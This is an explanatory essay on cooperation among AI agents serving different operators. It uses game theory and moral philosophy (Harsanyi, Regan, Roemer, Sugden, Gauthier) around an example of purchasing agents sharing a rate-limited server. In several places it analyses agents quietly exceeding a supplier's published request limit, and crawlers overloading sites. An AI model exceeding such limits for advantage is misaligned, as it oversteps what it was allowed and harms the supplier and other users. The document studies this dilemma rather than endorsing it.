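# Whether self-interested AI agents can keep to shared policies that none would choose alone

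## The Prisoner's Dilemma between agents with separate operators

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom can cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the name and a story about two prisoners held in separate cells by a prosecutor. The philosopher David Gauthier, who saw the game as a clue to the nature of morality, argued for constrained maximisation, a disposition to cooperate with those one expects to cooperate and to defect against the rest. An older and simpler idea is that people escape the dilemma by following a common rule.

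AI agents can now be in the same position. An agent here is an AI system that chooses between actions and acts in the world on someone's behalf. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it, sets its instructions and can change or replace it. When agents serve different operators, nobody is in charge of the joint result. Can such agents keep to a policy that none of them would choose alone, and what would hold them to it?

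### Two purchasing agents and one server

Suppose an online supplier publishes a limit on how many requests per minute an automated buyer may send to its server. Two purchasing agents, each with its own operator, buy from this supplier. Either can honour the limit or quietly exceed it. An agent that exceeds it sees price changes sooner and gets to scarce stock first, but the extra traffic slows the server for the other. The payoffs to one agent's operator are these:

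| | Other agent honours | Other agent exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **This agent honours** | 2 | 0 |
| **This agent exceeds** | 3 | 1 |

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, in which many assistants working for different users share an interface with a rate limit, and everyone waits longer if too many of them consume aggressively. The paper also cites a similar case that has already happened, in which crawlers competing to download training data from small code-hosting websites knocked some of the sites offline.

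If the other agent honours the limit, an agent earns 2 by honouring it and 3 by exceeding it. If the other exceeds it, the agent earns 0 by honouring it and 1 by exceeding it. Exceeding earns 1 more in both cases, so the agent doesn't need to predict what the other will do. Game theorists say that exceeding strictly dominates honouring. The other agent faces the same payoffs, so both exceed the limit and each operator gets 1, although each would get 2 if both agents honoured it. Current language models tend to defect when they play such a game once.

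The argument depends only on the ranking of each player's four payoffs. In the standard notation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out, the temptation payoff T (here 3) exceeds the reward R for mutual cooperation (2), which exceeds the punishment P for mutual defection (1), which exceeds the "sucker" payoff S (0). Each player has to know only its own payoffs, and nobody has to compare one operator's gains with another's, so one may count dollars and the other minutes. The exact numbers matter once agents have to weigh risks. In this example, R is also larger than the average of T and S (2 against 1.5), so two agents that took turns exploiting each other would do worse than two that always honoured the limit.

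### What makes a shared policy self-enforcing

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. When both agents honour the limit, either can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by exceeding it. When only one honours it, that agent can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by exceeding it too. When both exceed it, an agent that switches alone drops from 1 to 0. So the only equilibrium is for both agents to exceed the limit.

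A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation, including how it responds to others. A shared policy is one that several agents follow and that benefits each of them only if enough of the others follow it too. It is self-enforcing when no agent or operator gains by departing from it while the others keep to it. "Always honour the limit" is a good shared policy but is not self-enforcing, because an agent that exceeds the limit alone gets an extra 1. "Always exceed the limit" would be self-enforcing, but it leaves everyone with 1.

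There is some room between those two because a policy can be conditional. A policy of honouring the limit with agents that honour it differs from simply honouring it. Whether an agent gains by departing from that policy depends on what the agents can find out about one another and whether they will meet again, and the table includes neither.

### Three agents, or a hundred

Adding a third purchasing agent turns the example into a public goods game, in which each player may put a fixed stake into a common pot, the pot grows by some factor, and all players draw equal shares whether or not they contributed. Here an agent contributes by honouring the limit. Suppose each operator starts from 1, honouring requires a stake of 2, and the pot grows by half. Each stake of 2 then becomes 3 and returns 1 to each of the three operators. Honouring therefore leaves an agent's own operator 1 worse off and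 each of the other two 1 better off.

| | Both others honour | One other honours | Neither honours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **This agent honours** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **This agent exceeds** | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Exceeding again earns 1 more in every column, and the familiar 3, 2, 1 and 0 sit at the corners. The two-agent game has the same build: there, honouring costs 1 and gives the single other agent 2. For a group of *n* agents, the benefit of 2 spreads over *n* − 1 others, so that

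payoff = 1 + 2 × (number of others honouring) / (*n* − 1) − (1 if this agent honours).

The division by *n* − 1 makes the losses hard to notice in large groups. Among 101 agents, one that exceeds the limit still gains 1, while each of the others loses 0.02, which nobody could distinguish from a busy server's normal fluctuations.

Willis and colleagues use a slightly different scaling. A player receives *k* times the number of cooperators divided by *n*, plus 1 for defecting, so defection dominates whenever *k* is smaller than *n*. They set *k* = 2, which gives each player 2 under universal cooperation and 1 under universal defection, whatever the group size. A lone defector gets 3 − 2/*n* and a lone cooperator gets 2/*n*, so in large groups the payoffs are very close to those in this example.

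Not every crowded server is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a designer who assumes it is may fix the wrong problem. Suppose the server stays fast as long as at least two of the three agents honour the limit, and is slow otherwise. An agent that honours the limit gets 2 on a fast server and 0 on a slow one, while an agent that exceeds it gets 3 or 1. If exactly one of the other two honours the limit, honouring keeps the server fast and earns 2, while exceeding makes it slow and earns 1, so exceeding is no longer a dominant strategy. All three exceeding is still an equilibrium, but so is any arrangement in which two honour and one exceeds, and the problem becomes deciding which agent gets to exceed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "voting game" and warns that in a large group defection "almost dominates" anyway, since a player rarely knows that the group is exactly at the threshold.

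Exceeding also stops being the dominant strategy if an agent can switch to another supplier for a payoff between 1 and 2, because leaving then gives it a higher payoff than exceeding whenever the other agent exceeds.

### Copying without calculating

Nobody has to work through a payoff table for the limit to collapse. Replicator dynamics is a model of selection in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. Let *x* be the share of agents that honour the limit, and let agents meet in random pairs with the two-agent payoffs. Honouring earns 2*x* on average, exceeding earns 1 + 2*x*, and the population as a whole averages 1 + *x*. The model sets the growth of the honouring share equal to *x* times the gap between what honouring earns and the population average:

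rate of change of *x* = *x* × (2*x* − (1 + *x*)) = −*x*(1 − *x*).

This is negative for every mixed population. When 90 per cent of agents honour the limit, those that honour it earn 1.8 and those that exceed it earn 2.8, so the share honouring it shrinks and the average payoff falls from 1.9 towards 1. A population in which every agent honours the limit stays that way only because no agent is exceeding it for the others to copy, and a single agent that does so is enough to start the decline.

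With AI agents, the people who deploy them would do the copying. In Willis and colleagues' imitation model, a close relative of replicator dynamics, users tell one another which model they run, what broad instruction they gave it and how well it is doing for them, and the less successful users tend to copy the more successful. Users do not see the agent's strategy, which Willis and colleagues describe as typically opaque even to the person deploying it. So operators could fill a market with agents that break the limit without any operator having decided to break it.

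### The agent chooses, and so does the operator

On each side of the game, both the operator and the agent make choices. The operator chooses a model and its instructions in advance, and the agent later decides whether to send the extra requests. Either can face the dilemma. An agent told to find the best price may work out for itself that exceeding the limit helps. If the agents are entirely obedient, the operators face the dilemma when they choose between the instructions "respect published limits" and "get there first".

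*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) describes a case where the dilemma arises entirely at the operators' level. Two firms sell the same good, and the price falls as their total output rises. Each firm tells its software agent what the good costs to make, and the agents learn over many rounds how much to produce. The true cost is 1/2 for both firms. If both report it truthfully, each earns 1/36. But a firm that reports 3/8 while its rival is truthful earns 1/32, because its agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back in response, and the extra sales more than make up for the lower price. The rival has the same incentive. In the equilibrium between the firms, both report 2/5 and each earns only 1/50.

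Restrict the two firms to reporting either 1/2 or 2/5 and the result is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of about 0.031, 0.028, 0.020 and 0.018 in the places of 3, 2, 1 and 0. No agent in this story has a disposition to defect. Each does its best with the cost it received. (Manipulation by operators can also help: in another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, misreporting leaves both users better off than honesty would.)

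This is why the definition of "self-enforcing" mentions operators as well as agents. An agent that would never exceed the limit does not secure the policy if its operator can replace it with one that will. Making each agent faithful to its own operator does not help either. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning agents with different actors cannot prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) caution in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that treating the designers as the players lets theorists apply ordinary game theory but sidesteps the question of how the agent itself should learn or reason.

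### Three meanings of "without coordination"

People who ask whether agents can cooperate "without coordination" may have any of three absences in mind.

The assistants that Willis and colleagues describe are anonymous to one another and have no way to negotiate norms of use. Letting them communicate would not by itself change the payoffs. Two purchasing agents could promise each other to honour the limit, but each would still earn 1 more by exceeding it. Communication helps agents choose among several possible rules, and it can help them learn what the others are like.

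The dilemma also depends on the absence of any binding agreement. Conitzer and Oesterheld place their work in noncooperative game theory, which does not assume that groups of players can enforce their agreements. Enforcement can remove the dilemma, because a penalty larger than 1 for exceeding the limit makes honouring it the better choice in both columns.

The last is the absence of a common controller. If one party chose for both purchasing agents and cared about their total, it would compare 4 (both honour) with 3 (one does) and 2 (neither does), and there would be no dilemma. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, study the case in between, where a few AI providers each advise a large population of clients. They prove that in a single round, shared advice changes nothing unless some provider can be advising both sides of the same encounter. If one can, cooperation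 may appear. Their set-up can be applied to the payoffs used here, with one provider guiding 90 per cent of agents and a rival guiding 10 per cent, each seeking the highest total for its own clients. Honouring the limit lowers a client's payoff by 1 and raises that of the agent it meets by 2. Nine times in ten, that agent is another client of the large provider, so each decision to honour gives the large provider's clients an average of 1.8 in return for the 1 lost, and the provider tells them to honour the limit. The small provider's clients would get only 0.2 in return, so it tells them to exceed it. The large provider's clients end up worse off than the small one's, averaging 1.8 against 2.8. Under these payoffs, a provider gains by telling its clients to honour the limit only if it guides more than half of all agents.

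Strictly, "without coordination" means that all three are missing before the agents choose. Most mechanisms that might preserve a shared policy restore one of them, so a claim that agents cooperated "without coordination" is hard to assess without knowing which one was restored.

### Which systems count as separate

Two agents are separate players when different parties set their instructions and collect the payoffs. Agents from different developers usually qualify. So do two copies of one model under different operators, a situation Conitzer and Oesterheld expect to be normal for software. Ten agents that a single company runs for its own benefit are one player. Shaki and colleagues describe how a shared developer might one day amount to a common controller, but they present this as a future possibility because today's models typically aim to be useful to the individual user.

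Agents that transact for users are already on the market. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its dots agents pay for purchases, starting with Pro subscribers in the United States. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase and approves it with a check such as a fingerprint. OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time. Meta's Muse, released in September, books, buys and negotiates for its user, according to Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026). PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026) describes retailers putting their own shopping agents on their websites. Some sellers, including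 Amazon, refuse outside agents, so the running example applies only to shops that allow them.

OpenAI's approval step covers what the user buys but not how many times the agent queried the shop beforehand, which is the choice at issue here. Willis and colleagues argue that agents make such decisions too quickly and too often for a person to approve each one, and that people will have to oversee the policy instead.

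Anyone who designs or judges such a policy needs answers to six questions. The order matters because a test of a rule means little if nobody has first written down what the agents stood to gain by breaking it.

1. What game are the agents in? This takes the payoffs to each operator, a check for thresholds and exits, and a check that the players really are separate.
2. What does the rule require in every situation an agent may meet? "Honour the limit" leaves open what to do while another agent is flooding the server.
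3. Does adopting the rule pay a single operator, given how many others have adopted it and how well the agents can tell each other apart?
4. What keeps an operator from departing later: inspection of the other agents' policies, the likelihood that similar agents reason alike, the prospect of meeting again, or an outside enforcer?
5. If several rules would serve, how do agents that cannot talk end up on the same one?
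6. Does the rule hold against agents built to exploit it, and does anyone outside the arrangement, such as the supplier or its human customers, pay for its success?

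## Writing the rule that everyone would be better off following

A rule for the two purchasing agents has to leave both operators better off than they would be if everyone broke it, and it has to cover cases where someone doesn't comply. Philosophers and economists worked on such rules long before AI agents existed. Several of them pick a rule by asking what would happen if everyone followed it, but they disagree about whose gain should count and what a follower should do once somebody else breaks the rule. Both disagreements matter if operators care only about their own payoffs.

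### Choosing the rule with the best total

Utilitarianism judges conduct by the total good it produces. Harsanyi (1985), in *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice*, distinguishes two versions. An act utilitarian chooses the act with the highest expected total in the situation at hand. A rule utilitarian follows the rule that would give the highest expected total if all morally motivated people followed it in all similar situations. Harsanyi traces the difference to what each assumes about other people. An act utilitarian treats everyone else's strategy as fixed, while a rule utilitarian assumes that all utilitarians will use the same strategy, and so in effect chooses for all of them at once.

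Applying Harsanyi's test to the purchasing agents requires adding the two operators' payoffs together, which the Prisoner's Dilemma does not. The total is 4 if both agents follow "honour the limit" and 2 if both follow "exceed the limit", so the test selects honouring. But an act utilitarian would honour the limit without any rule, because doing so lowers its own operator's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other agent does. Adopting the total as their goal is therefore enough to remove the agents' dilemma.

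Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, proves that a Prisoner's Dilemma needs players with different goals. Suppose several people share one goal and each has a dominant act, but all choosing their dominant acts gives a worse result than some other pattern of acts. If they switch from the better pattern to their dominant acts one at a time, no switch can make the result worse, because each new act is dominant. So the final pattern can't be worse than the first, which contradicts the supposition.

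The rule makes more difference in a different game, where the server stays fast as long as two of its three agents honour the limit. If all three exceed it, the payoffs total 3. If one agent alone switches to honouring it, that agent loses 1 and the server stays slow, so the total falls to 2. Three act utilitarians can therefore remain at 3, each doing the best it can given the others' choices, although the total would be 6 if all three honoured the limit and 7 if exactly two did. Rule utilitarians avoid this outcome because each compares everyone exceeding the limit with everyone honouring it.

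### Keeping each agent's own payoff

Operators who want only their own payoffs have no reason to maximize the total payoff. Roemer (2017), in *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism*, keeps the payoffs the same but changes the question each player asks. A Nash player asks which strategy is best given what the others are playing. A player whom Roemer calls Kantian, after Kant's test of whether one could will a principle as a universal law, asks which single strategy it would like everyone to play. To answer, it needs to consider only its own payoff. If every player gives the same answer, that strategy is a simple Kantian equilibrium.

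Suppose both purchasing agents honour the limit with probability *p*. Each then expects

2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + *p*,

which is highest at *p* = 1. Each agent would like both to honour the limit every time.

That result depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for exceeding the limit alone rises from 3 to 5, the ranking of outcomes stays the same, so by that ranking the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the expected payoff becomes 1 + 3*p* − 2*p*², which peaks at *p* = 3/4, where each agent earns 2.125 instead of 2. The best common rule is then to break the limit a quarter of the time, because the occasional 5 more than makes up for the occasional 0 or 1. On the three-agent server with a threshold, the best shared probability of honouring the limit is about 0.91, since a single breach does no damage. A designer should therefore treat "everyone always complies" as a first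 guess at the best common rule and check it against the payoffs.

Roemer also proves that a simple Kantian equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. The proof applies to symmetric games in which a player's payoff always rises, or always falls, as the others contribute more. The purchasing agents' game is one of these, because each agent always gains when the other becomes more likely to honour the limit.

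### When the agents are not alike

Both agents in the example have the same payoffs and the same two options. Real operators differ in size and in how much they value speed, so there may be no single strategy that is best for everyone. For such cases, Roemer (2018), in *How we cooperate*, uses a multiplicative version of the test. A set of contributions passes if no player would want to scale everyone's contribution up or down by the same factor.

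The effect of changing every agent's action by "the same factor" depends on the units chosen. Suppose each agent can send up to 100 requests a minute, and agent A sends 80 while agent B sends 40. If everyone cuts requests by a tenth, A gives up 8 and B gives up 4. If we instead measure how many requests each agent holds back from its maximum, A holds back 20 and B holds back 60. If everyone then holds back a tenth more, A gives up only 2 requests and B gives up 6. A's operator will favour the second measure and B's operator the first. Changing the measure in this way does not change a game's Nash equilibria, but it can change its Kantian equilibria. *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (2026) concludes that the scale is part of the decision problem, not just notation.

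Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, defines "acting alike" by results instead. Different players' strategies count as alike if, when played together, they split the gain over the uncooperative outcome equally or proportionally. Every player then does better than in the Nash equilibrium, which Grillo says other theories of universalisation do not guarantee. This looks like a minimum requirement for operators who answer to nobody, since none of them would accept a rule that left them worse off than if everyone defected. It may not be enough, however. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026) argues that unequal agents can fail to reach stable Kantian cooperation even after solving the commitment problem, though redistributing resources beforehand can remove one of the obstacles.

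### Asking what "we" should do

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the fullest theories of team reasoning, which treats the group rather than the individual as the decision-maker. In *Theories of Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) explain that each player in standard game theory asks "What should I do?", while a team reasoner asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of actions that best serves the group, and then does its part in that combination.

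Gold and Sugden write this out as an inference with explicit premises. An agent may conclude that it should do its part if:

- it belongs to the group;
- it is common knowledge that every member identifies with the group, that is, thinks of it as a single unit pursuing a single objective;
- it is common knowledge that every member wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible;
- it is common knowledge that one particular combination of actions achieves this.

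Common knowledge is a strong condition. Everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

If the purchasing agents treated the sum of their payoffs as the group's payoff, both would keep to the limit, as they would under a common controller. But rival firms may not want to judge outcomes by their combined payoff. *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit* (Sugden, 2014) proposes a version of team reasoning in which members pursue common interests instead of maximising a common utility function, and can coordinate by following existing practices. This version fits two competitors that both gain from a fast server better than the model of a team with one objective does.

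Gold and Sugden report that when people play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, anonymously and for money, typically between 40 and 50 per cent cooperate. This counts against the prediction that everyone defects, but it is weak evidence for team reasoning in particular, because people who are altruistic or who ask Roemer's question could cooperate at the same rate.

### What to do when somebody breaks the rule

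A rule that does best when everyone follows it can do badly when one agent does not. Regan shows why this is hard to repair, using an example in which two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. "Push" is the best instruction for both to follow. But if Poof doesn't push, the result is worth 0 if Whiff follows the instruction and 6 if Whiff doesn't.

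The obvious repair still allows a worse outcome. It makes the rule conditional, so that each person pushes if the other pushes and otherwise refrains. The two people comply fully if they both push, which yields 10, but also if they both refrain, which yields 6. Likewise, two purchasing agents that both exceed the limit are fully obeying the rule "honour the limit if the other agent does, and exceed it if the other agent does".

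One could make only Whiff's instruction conditional and tell Poof to push regardless. Full compliance then guarantees 10, but it also does so if both are told to push regardless. The two sets of instructions differ on what Whiff should do if Poof doesn't push. Ranking rules by their results under full compliance can't show which instruction is better, because Poof always pushes under full compliance. A designer has to test the clauses for non-compliance separately.

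Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, is closer to a procedure than to a list of acts. An agent using it should:

1. hold itself ready to join a common effort;
2. work out which other agents are also willing and understand the situation;
3. find out how everybody else is behaving or would respond;
4. identify the best plan for the willing agents, given that behaviour;
5. do its own part in the plan.

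If nobody else is willing to cooperate, the agent does the most good it can alone. Regan calls a theory adaptable if the agents that satisfy it, however many there are, together produce the best results possible given what the rest do. He proves that no theory of the form "do the act that …" can be adaptable, so his own theory also prescribes a way of deciding.

The second step is demanding. Regan doesn't count it as co-operation if Poof pushes by mistake, or pushes while believing that Whiff is selfish and confused, even if the result is worth 10. Co-operators need some correct beliefs about each other's motives and understanding, and no false ones further up the chain of beliefs about beliefs. Agents that can't inspect one another would struggle to meet this standard.

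Small lapses can matter a great deal when a rule works only if everybody follows it. *Consequentialism and voting*, a blog post, reworks an example of Harsanyi's in which 1,000 voters all favour a measure that passes only if every one of them votes. Harsanyi thought act utilitarians would probably let the measure fail, since each would vote only if reasonably sure of the other 999. In the post's version, each person loses 1 unit of utility by voting, and the measure is worth 2,000 to the group. An act utilitarian should then vote if the chance that all the others will is at least 1 in 2,000, which is far less than reasonably sure. And if the chance that at least one person forgets or falls ill is above one half, loyal rule-followers do worse on average than people who stay at home, because together they lose nearly 1,000 every time and usually gain nothing. The post's author concedes in the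 comments that act utilitarians who had watched everyone abstain might go on abstaining, a trap that committed voters would escape.

Roemer's answer to non-compliance is that some people are conditional Kantians, who will do their part once the share of others they see doing theirs reaches a threshold. Suppose ten purchasing agents have thresholds running from 0 to 90 per cent in steps of ten. The first honours the limit unconditionally, which satisfies the second, and so on until all ten comply. If the first agent is replaced with one that always exceeds the limit, none of the others complies. Roemer notes that a strike among conditional Kantians can likewise unravel if even a few workers cross the picket line. In a related result, *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026) shows that whether Kantian behaviour is stable in a population that includes Nash players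 depends on the starting point from which the Kantians imagine everyone changing.

Bacharach's version of team reasoning also allows for doubt. As Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, explains, Bacharach thought that the possibility of mutual gain in a Prisoner's Dilemma can prompt a player to think in terms of "we", but that the thought of a double-cross can stop it. A team reasoner therefore looks for the plan that does best on average when some members may not be reasoning as a team. Let *w* be the chance that each purchasing agent reasons this way, let agents that don't do so exceed the limit, and let *F* be the value the group places on one agent honouring the limit while the other exceeds it. The plan "honour the limit" is then worth

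4*w*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*F* + 2(1 − *w*)²,

against 2 for exceeding. If the group simply adds up payoffs, *F* is 3 and the plan is worth 2 + 2*w*, so any chance at all justifies it. If the group thinks one-sided exploitation so unfair that it sets *F* at 1, the plan is worth following only when *w* is above one half.

Now let the other purchasing agent be certain to exceed the limit. The accounts give different instructions, and they are not equally attractive to whoever is paying for the agent:

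| Rule this agent follows | Its choice against a known rule-breaker | Payoff to its own operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's best rule for the total | Honour | 0 |
| Regan's procedure, aiming at the total | Honour | 0 |
| Roemer's question, asked unconditionally | Honour | 0 |
| Roemer's question, with a threshold the other agent has failed to meet | Exceed | 1 |
| Gold and Sugden's inference | None, because a premise is false | Depends on the fallback |

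Regan's entry follows from the theory's goal, though it may look odd for a theory built to cope with non-co-operators. An agent that honours the limit alone still raises the total from 2 to 3, and the theory allows that gain to go to anyone.

### Why the common benefit does not move a self-interested agent

All these accounts compare a world in which both agents honour the limit with one in which both exceed it, but neither agent alone chooses between those worlds. Each still earns 1 more by exceeding the limit, even if it is certain that the other will honour it. So an agent may know that everyone would gain if everyone followed the rule, and still have no self-interested reason to follow it.

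Roemer says that Kantian reasoning needs trust that the others will reason the same way and not take advantage. Trust removes the fear of ending up with 0 but leaves the temptation of 3, and an agent that fully trusts its counterpart can exploit it with confidence. Roemer's list of preconditions in *How we cooperate* also includes a desire to cooperate, which a purely self-interested operator lacks. He accepts the Nash equilibrium as the rational solution in a game that really is played once. But he claims that people are seldom in such games, and that many of them do the right thing out of habit and morality, such as those who recycle although nobody would notice if they didn't.

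Harsanyi and Regan reply more briefly that they never set out to persuade egoists. Their theories are for agents who already want the best overall result. Regan does consider two prisoners with separate goals who resist the temptation to defect, and suggests that a slight extension of his account might cover them, since they share an interest in overcoming the dilemma. He doesn't pursue the idea. It would need an argument that this shared interest gives each prisoner a reason to forgo the extra payoff from defecting, and the payoff table contains no such reason.

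Gold and Sugden reply that "I should defect" also depends on a premise, that the individual is the unit that acts. Individual and team reasoners start from incompatible premises, and both reason validly. Individual reasoning is even a special case of team reasoning, with a team of one. This is a good answer to anyone who calls cooperation inherently irrational, but it gives a purchasing agent's operator no reason to switch to team reasoning. The operator keeps its own profits, and the argument doesn't make it part of a team with a competitor.

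Another reply is that moral norms change the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) describes the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's example of two soldiers who must each decide whether to stay at their mortars or flee, with the same payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A promise to stay won't by itself keep them there, but Ullmann-Margalit suggests that a commitment to keeping promises, and to punishing those who break them, can. Cristina Bicchieri's later account makes that commitment conditional. People comply with a social norm if they expect enough others to comply and also believe that enough others expect compliance. Where this works, the dilemma becomes a coordination problem, in which complying is the better choice as long as the others do. Software has no upbringing to supply such commitments, so an operator would have to build them in, and the operator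 has its own payoff to consider.

So the objection holds for the agents in the running example. Following the rule can be in an agent's own interest only if other agents treat rule-followers differently from everyone else, or if the agents' choices are not independent. Gauthier's case for constrained maximisation depends on the first possibility.

### "What if everyone did this?" in language models

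In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested a version of Roemer's question on language models, using a simulation called GovSim. Groups of five agents shared a resource, such as a lake full of fish, for up to twelve simulated months. Each month the agents decided how much to take and could talk to one another, and then the remaining stock grew back. Most models destroyed the resource, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents did significantly better when the researchers added a universalising thought to their prompts, roughly "if everyone takes more than this amount, the stock will shrink".

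That sentence may have helped because, besides inviting the agents to think about everyone, it told them the sustainable quota, which they might have failed to work out for themselves. Cooperation was also easier than in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that empties a lake in March has nothing to catch in April, so even a selfish one has some reason to hold back. The result supports putting the universal question, along with the calculated quota, into the instructions of agents that share a resource over time. It doesn't show that the question would restrain an agent that gains by breaking the limit and never has to deal with the consequences. The models tested were also far weaker than those of late 2026.

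At least one developer has published guidance asking its models to choose between policies. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic encourages Claude to imagine all the people who might plausibly send a given message and to ask which way of responding would be best across all of them. The reasoning resembles Harsanyi's, but he had to assume that everyone who follows the rule uses the same strategy, while a developer that trains one model and serves it to millions of people can come close to making that true.

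But the guidance is about one model's answers to many users, not an agreement among competing agents, and Anthropic can't extend it to an agent that another company trains. If a Claude-based purchasing agent honoured the supplier's limit because that is the best policy for all agents, and its competitor's agent had instructions to get there first, the competitor's operator would earn 3 and Claude's would earn 0.

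## Working out whether adopting the rule pays one agent

Everyone loses when everyone breaks the limit, but that gives no single agent a reason to keep it. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) accepts that what defeats a group's purposes need not defeat the purposes of any one member. In 1967 he had gone further, writing that anyone who needs a non-moral reason for being moral cannot have one. By 1983 he thought he had found such a reason. An agent that always takes the action that benefits it most makes the most of every opportunity it gets, but it gets worse opportunities if others can see how it chooses.

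### From Hobbes's Foole to a choice between dispositions

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break his agreements whenever that benefits him. Hobbes replies that no society would admit someone who openly reasons this way, except by mistake. He also wants a sovereign to punish those who break agreements.

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, tries to answer Hobbes's Foole without relying on a sovereign to enforce agreements. He had published a version of the central argument in 1985 as "Maximization Constrained". He grants that it is rational to agree to a fair and efficient arrangement and asks whether it is also rational to comply. To answer this, he compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the highest payoff to itself, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximiser does its part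 in a joint plan under two conditions. The plan must leave it better off, on fair terms, than if everyone acted separately, and it must expect to do better by playing its part than it would if everyone acted separately.

With the payoffs in the running example, a constrained purchasing agent keeps to the limit when it thinks the other agent is more likely than not to do the same.

Suppose an operator is choosing between deploying a straightforward agent and a constrained one, and treats the other agent's chance of honouring the limit, *P*, as fixed. The straightforward agent earns 1 + 2*P*, while the constrained one earns 2*P* whenever it honours the limit. This is the dominance argument again, and it favours the straightforward agent.

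Gauthier argues that *P* depends on which agent the operator deploys. If each agent sees the other's disposition perfectly, and *r* is the share of constrained agents among those it may meet, a constrained agent earns 2 with other constrained agents and 1 with the rest, an average of 1 + *r*. A straightforward agent never makes a losing choice, but it earns 1 with everybody because no agent it meets is willing to honour the limit with it.

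Gauthier means this to hold for a single encounter. He argues that someone who knew she would face such a conflict only once in her life would still do better as a conditional cooperator, if the parties could read each other reliably. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that many interpreters have nevertheless read repeated encounters into the argument. In a series of encounters, according to McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988), constrained and unconstrained maximisers may both cooperate while there are rounds to come. But only a constrained maximiser cooperates in a round that it knows to be the last, and only if it expects the other player to be constrained too. It then accepts a payoff of 2 when it could have had 3, with no later round in which to recover the difference.

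### How well the agents have to recognise each other

Because nobody can read dispositions perfectly, Gauthier assumes that agents are translucent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than by chance but not with certainty. Whether constraint benefits an agent then depends on how often agents misread each other's dispositions.

Scale the payoffs so that exploiting the other agent is worth 1, mutual cooperation *u″*, mutual defection *u′*, and being the victim 0. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a straightforward maximiser gets a constrained one to cooperate and exploits it. In all other cases both defect and earn *u′*. The average payoffs are:

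constrained: *u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*

straightforward: *u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*)

A constrained maximiser gains *u″* − *u′* whenever it finds a partner and loses *u′* whenever an exploiter fools it. A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − *u′* whenever it fools somebody. Setting the top line above the bottom one and dividing by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) gives the translucency condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/(*r*(*u″* − *u′*)).

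The first fraction compares the gain from exploiting with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the constrained agent's losses to exploiters, and it grows as constrained agents become rarer.

For the running payoffs, *u″* is 2/3 and *u′* is 1/3, so the condition reduces to *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*. The required ratio rises with the payoff from exploiting the other agent. If that payoff were 5 instead of 3, the condition would be *p*/*q* > 3 + 1/*r*, and in a population split evenly between the two kinds, the ratio would have to exceed 5 instead of 3.

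A constrained maximiser can expect to do better than a straightforward one only if its chance of joining a cooperative agreement is high enough to outweigh the losses from occasional exploitation. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* adds this condition to correct a 1975 essay by Gauthier. He had argued that a constrained maximiser must expect more because it has some chance of joining such an agreement and a straightforward one has none.

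The derivation leaves out one kind of mistake. A constrained agent may recognise another without being recognised in return, and it then honours the limit alone. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, extends the argument to cover such accidental exploitation. With the running payoffs the correction is easy, because honouring always costs an agent 1 and gives the other 2. If each constrained agent recognises another with probability *p*, then in meetings among themselves it pays *p* on average and receives 2*p*, for a net gain of *p*. So *p* can stand for the share of constrained agents that pass a test of their disposition, and *q* for the share of straightforward agents that wrongly pass it. For a test that passes 90 per cent of constrained agents, the requirement looks like this:

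| Share of constrained agents (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed | Share of straightforward agents passing must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.9% |

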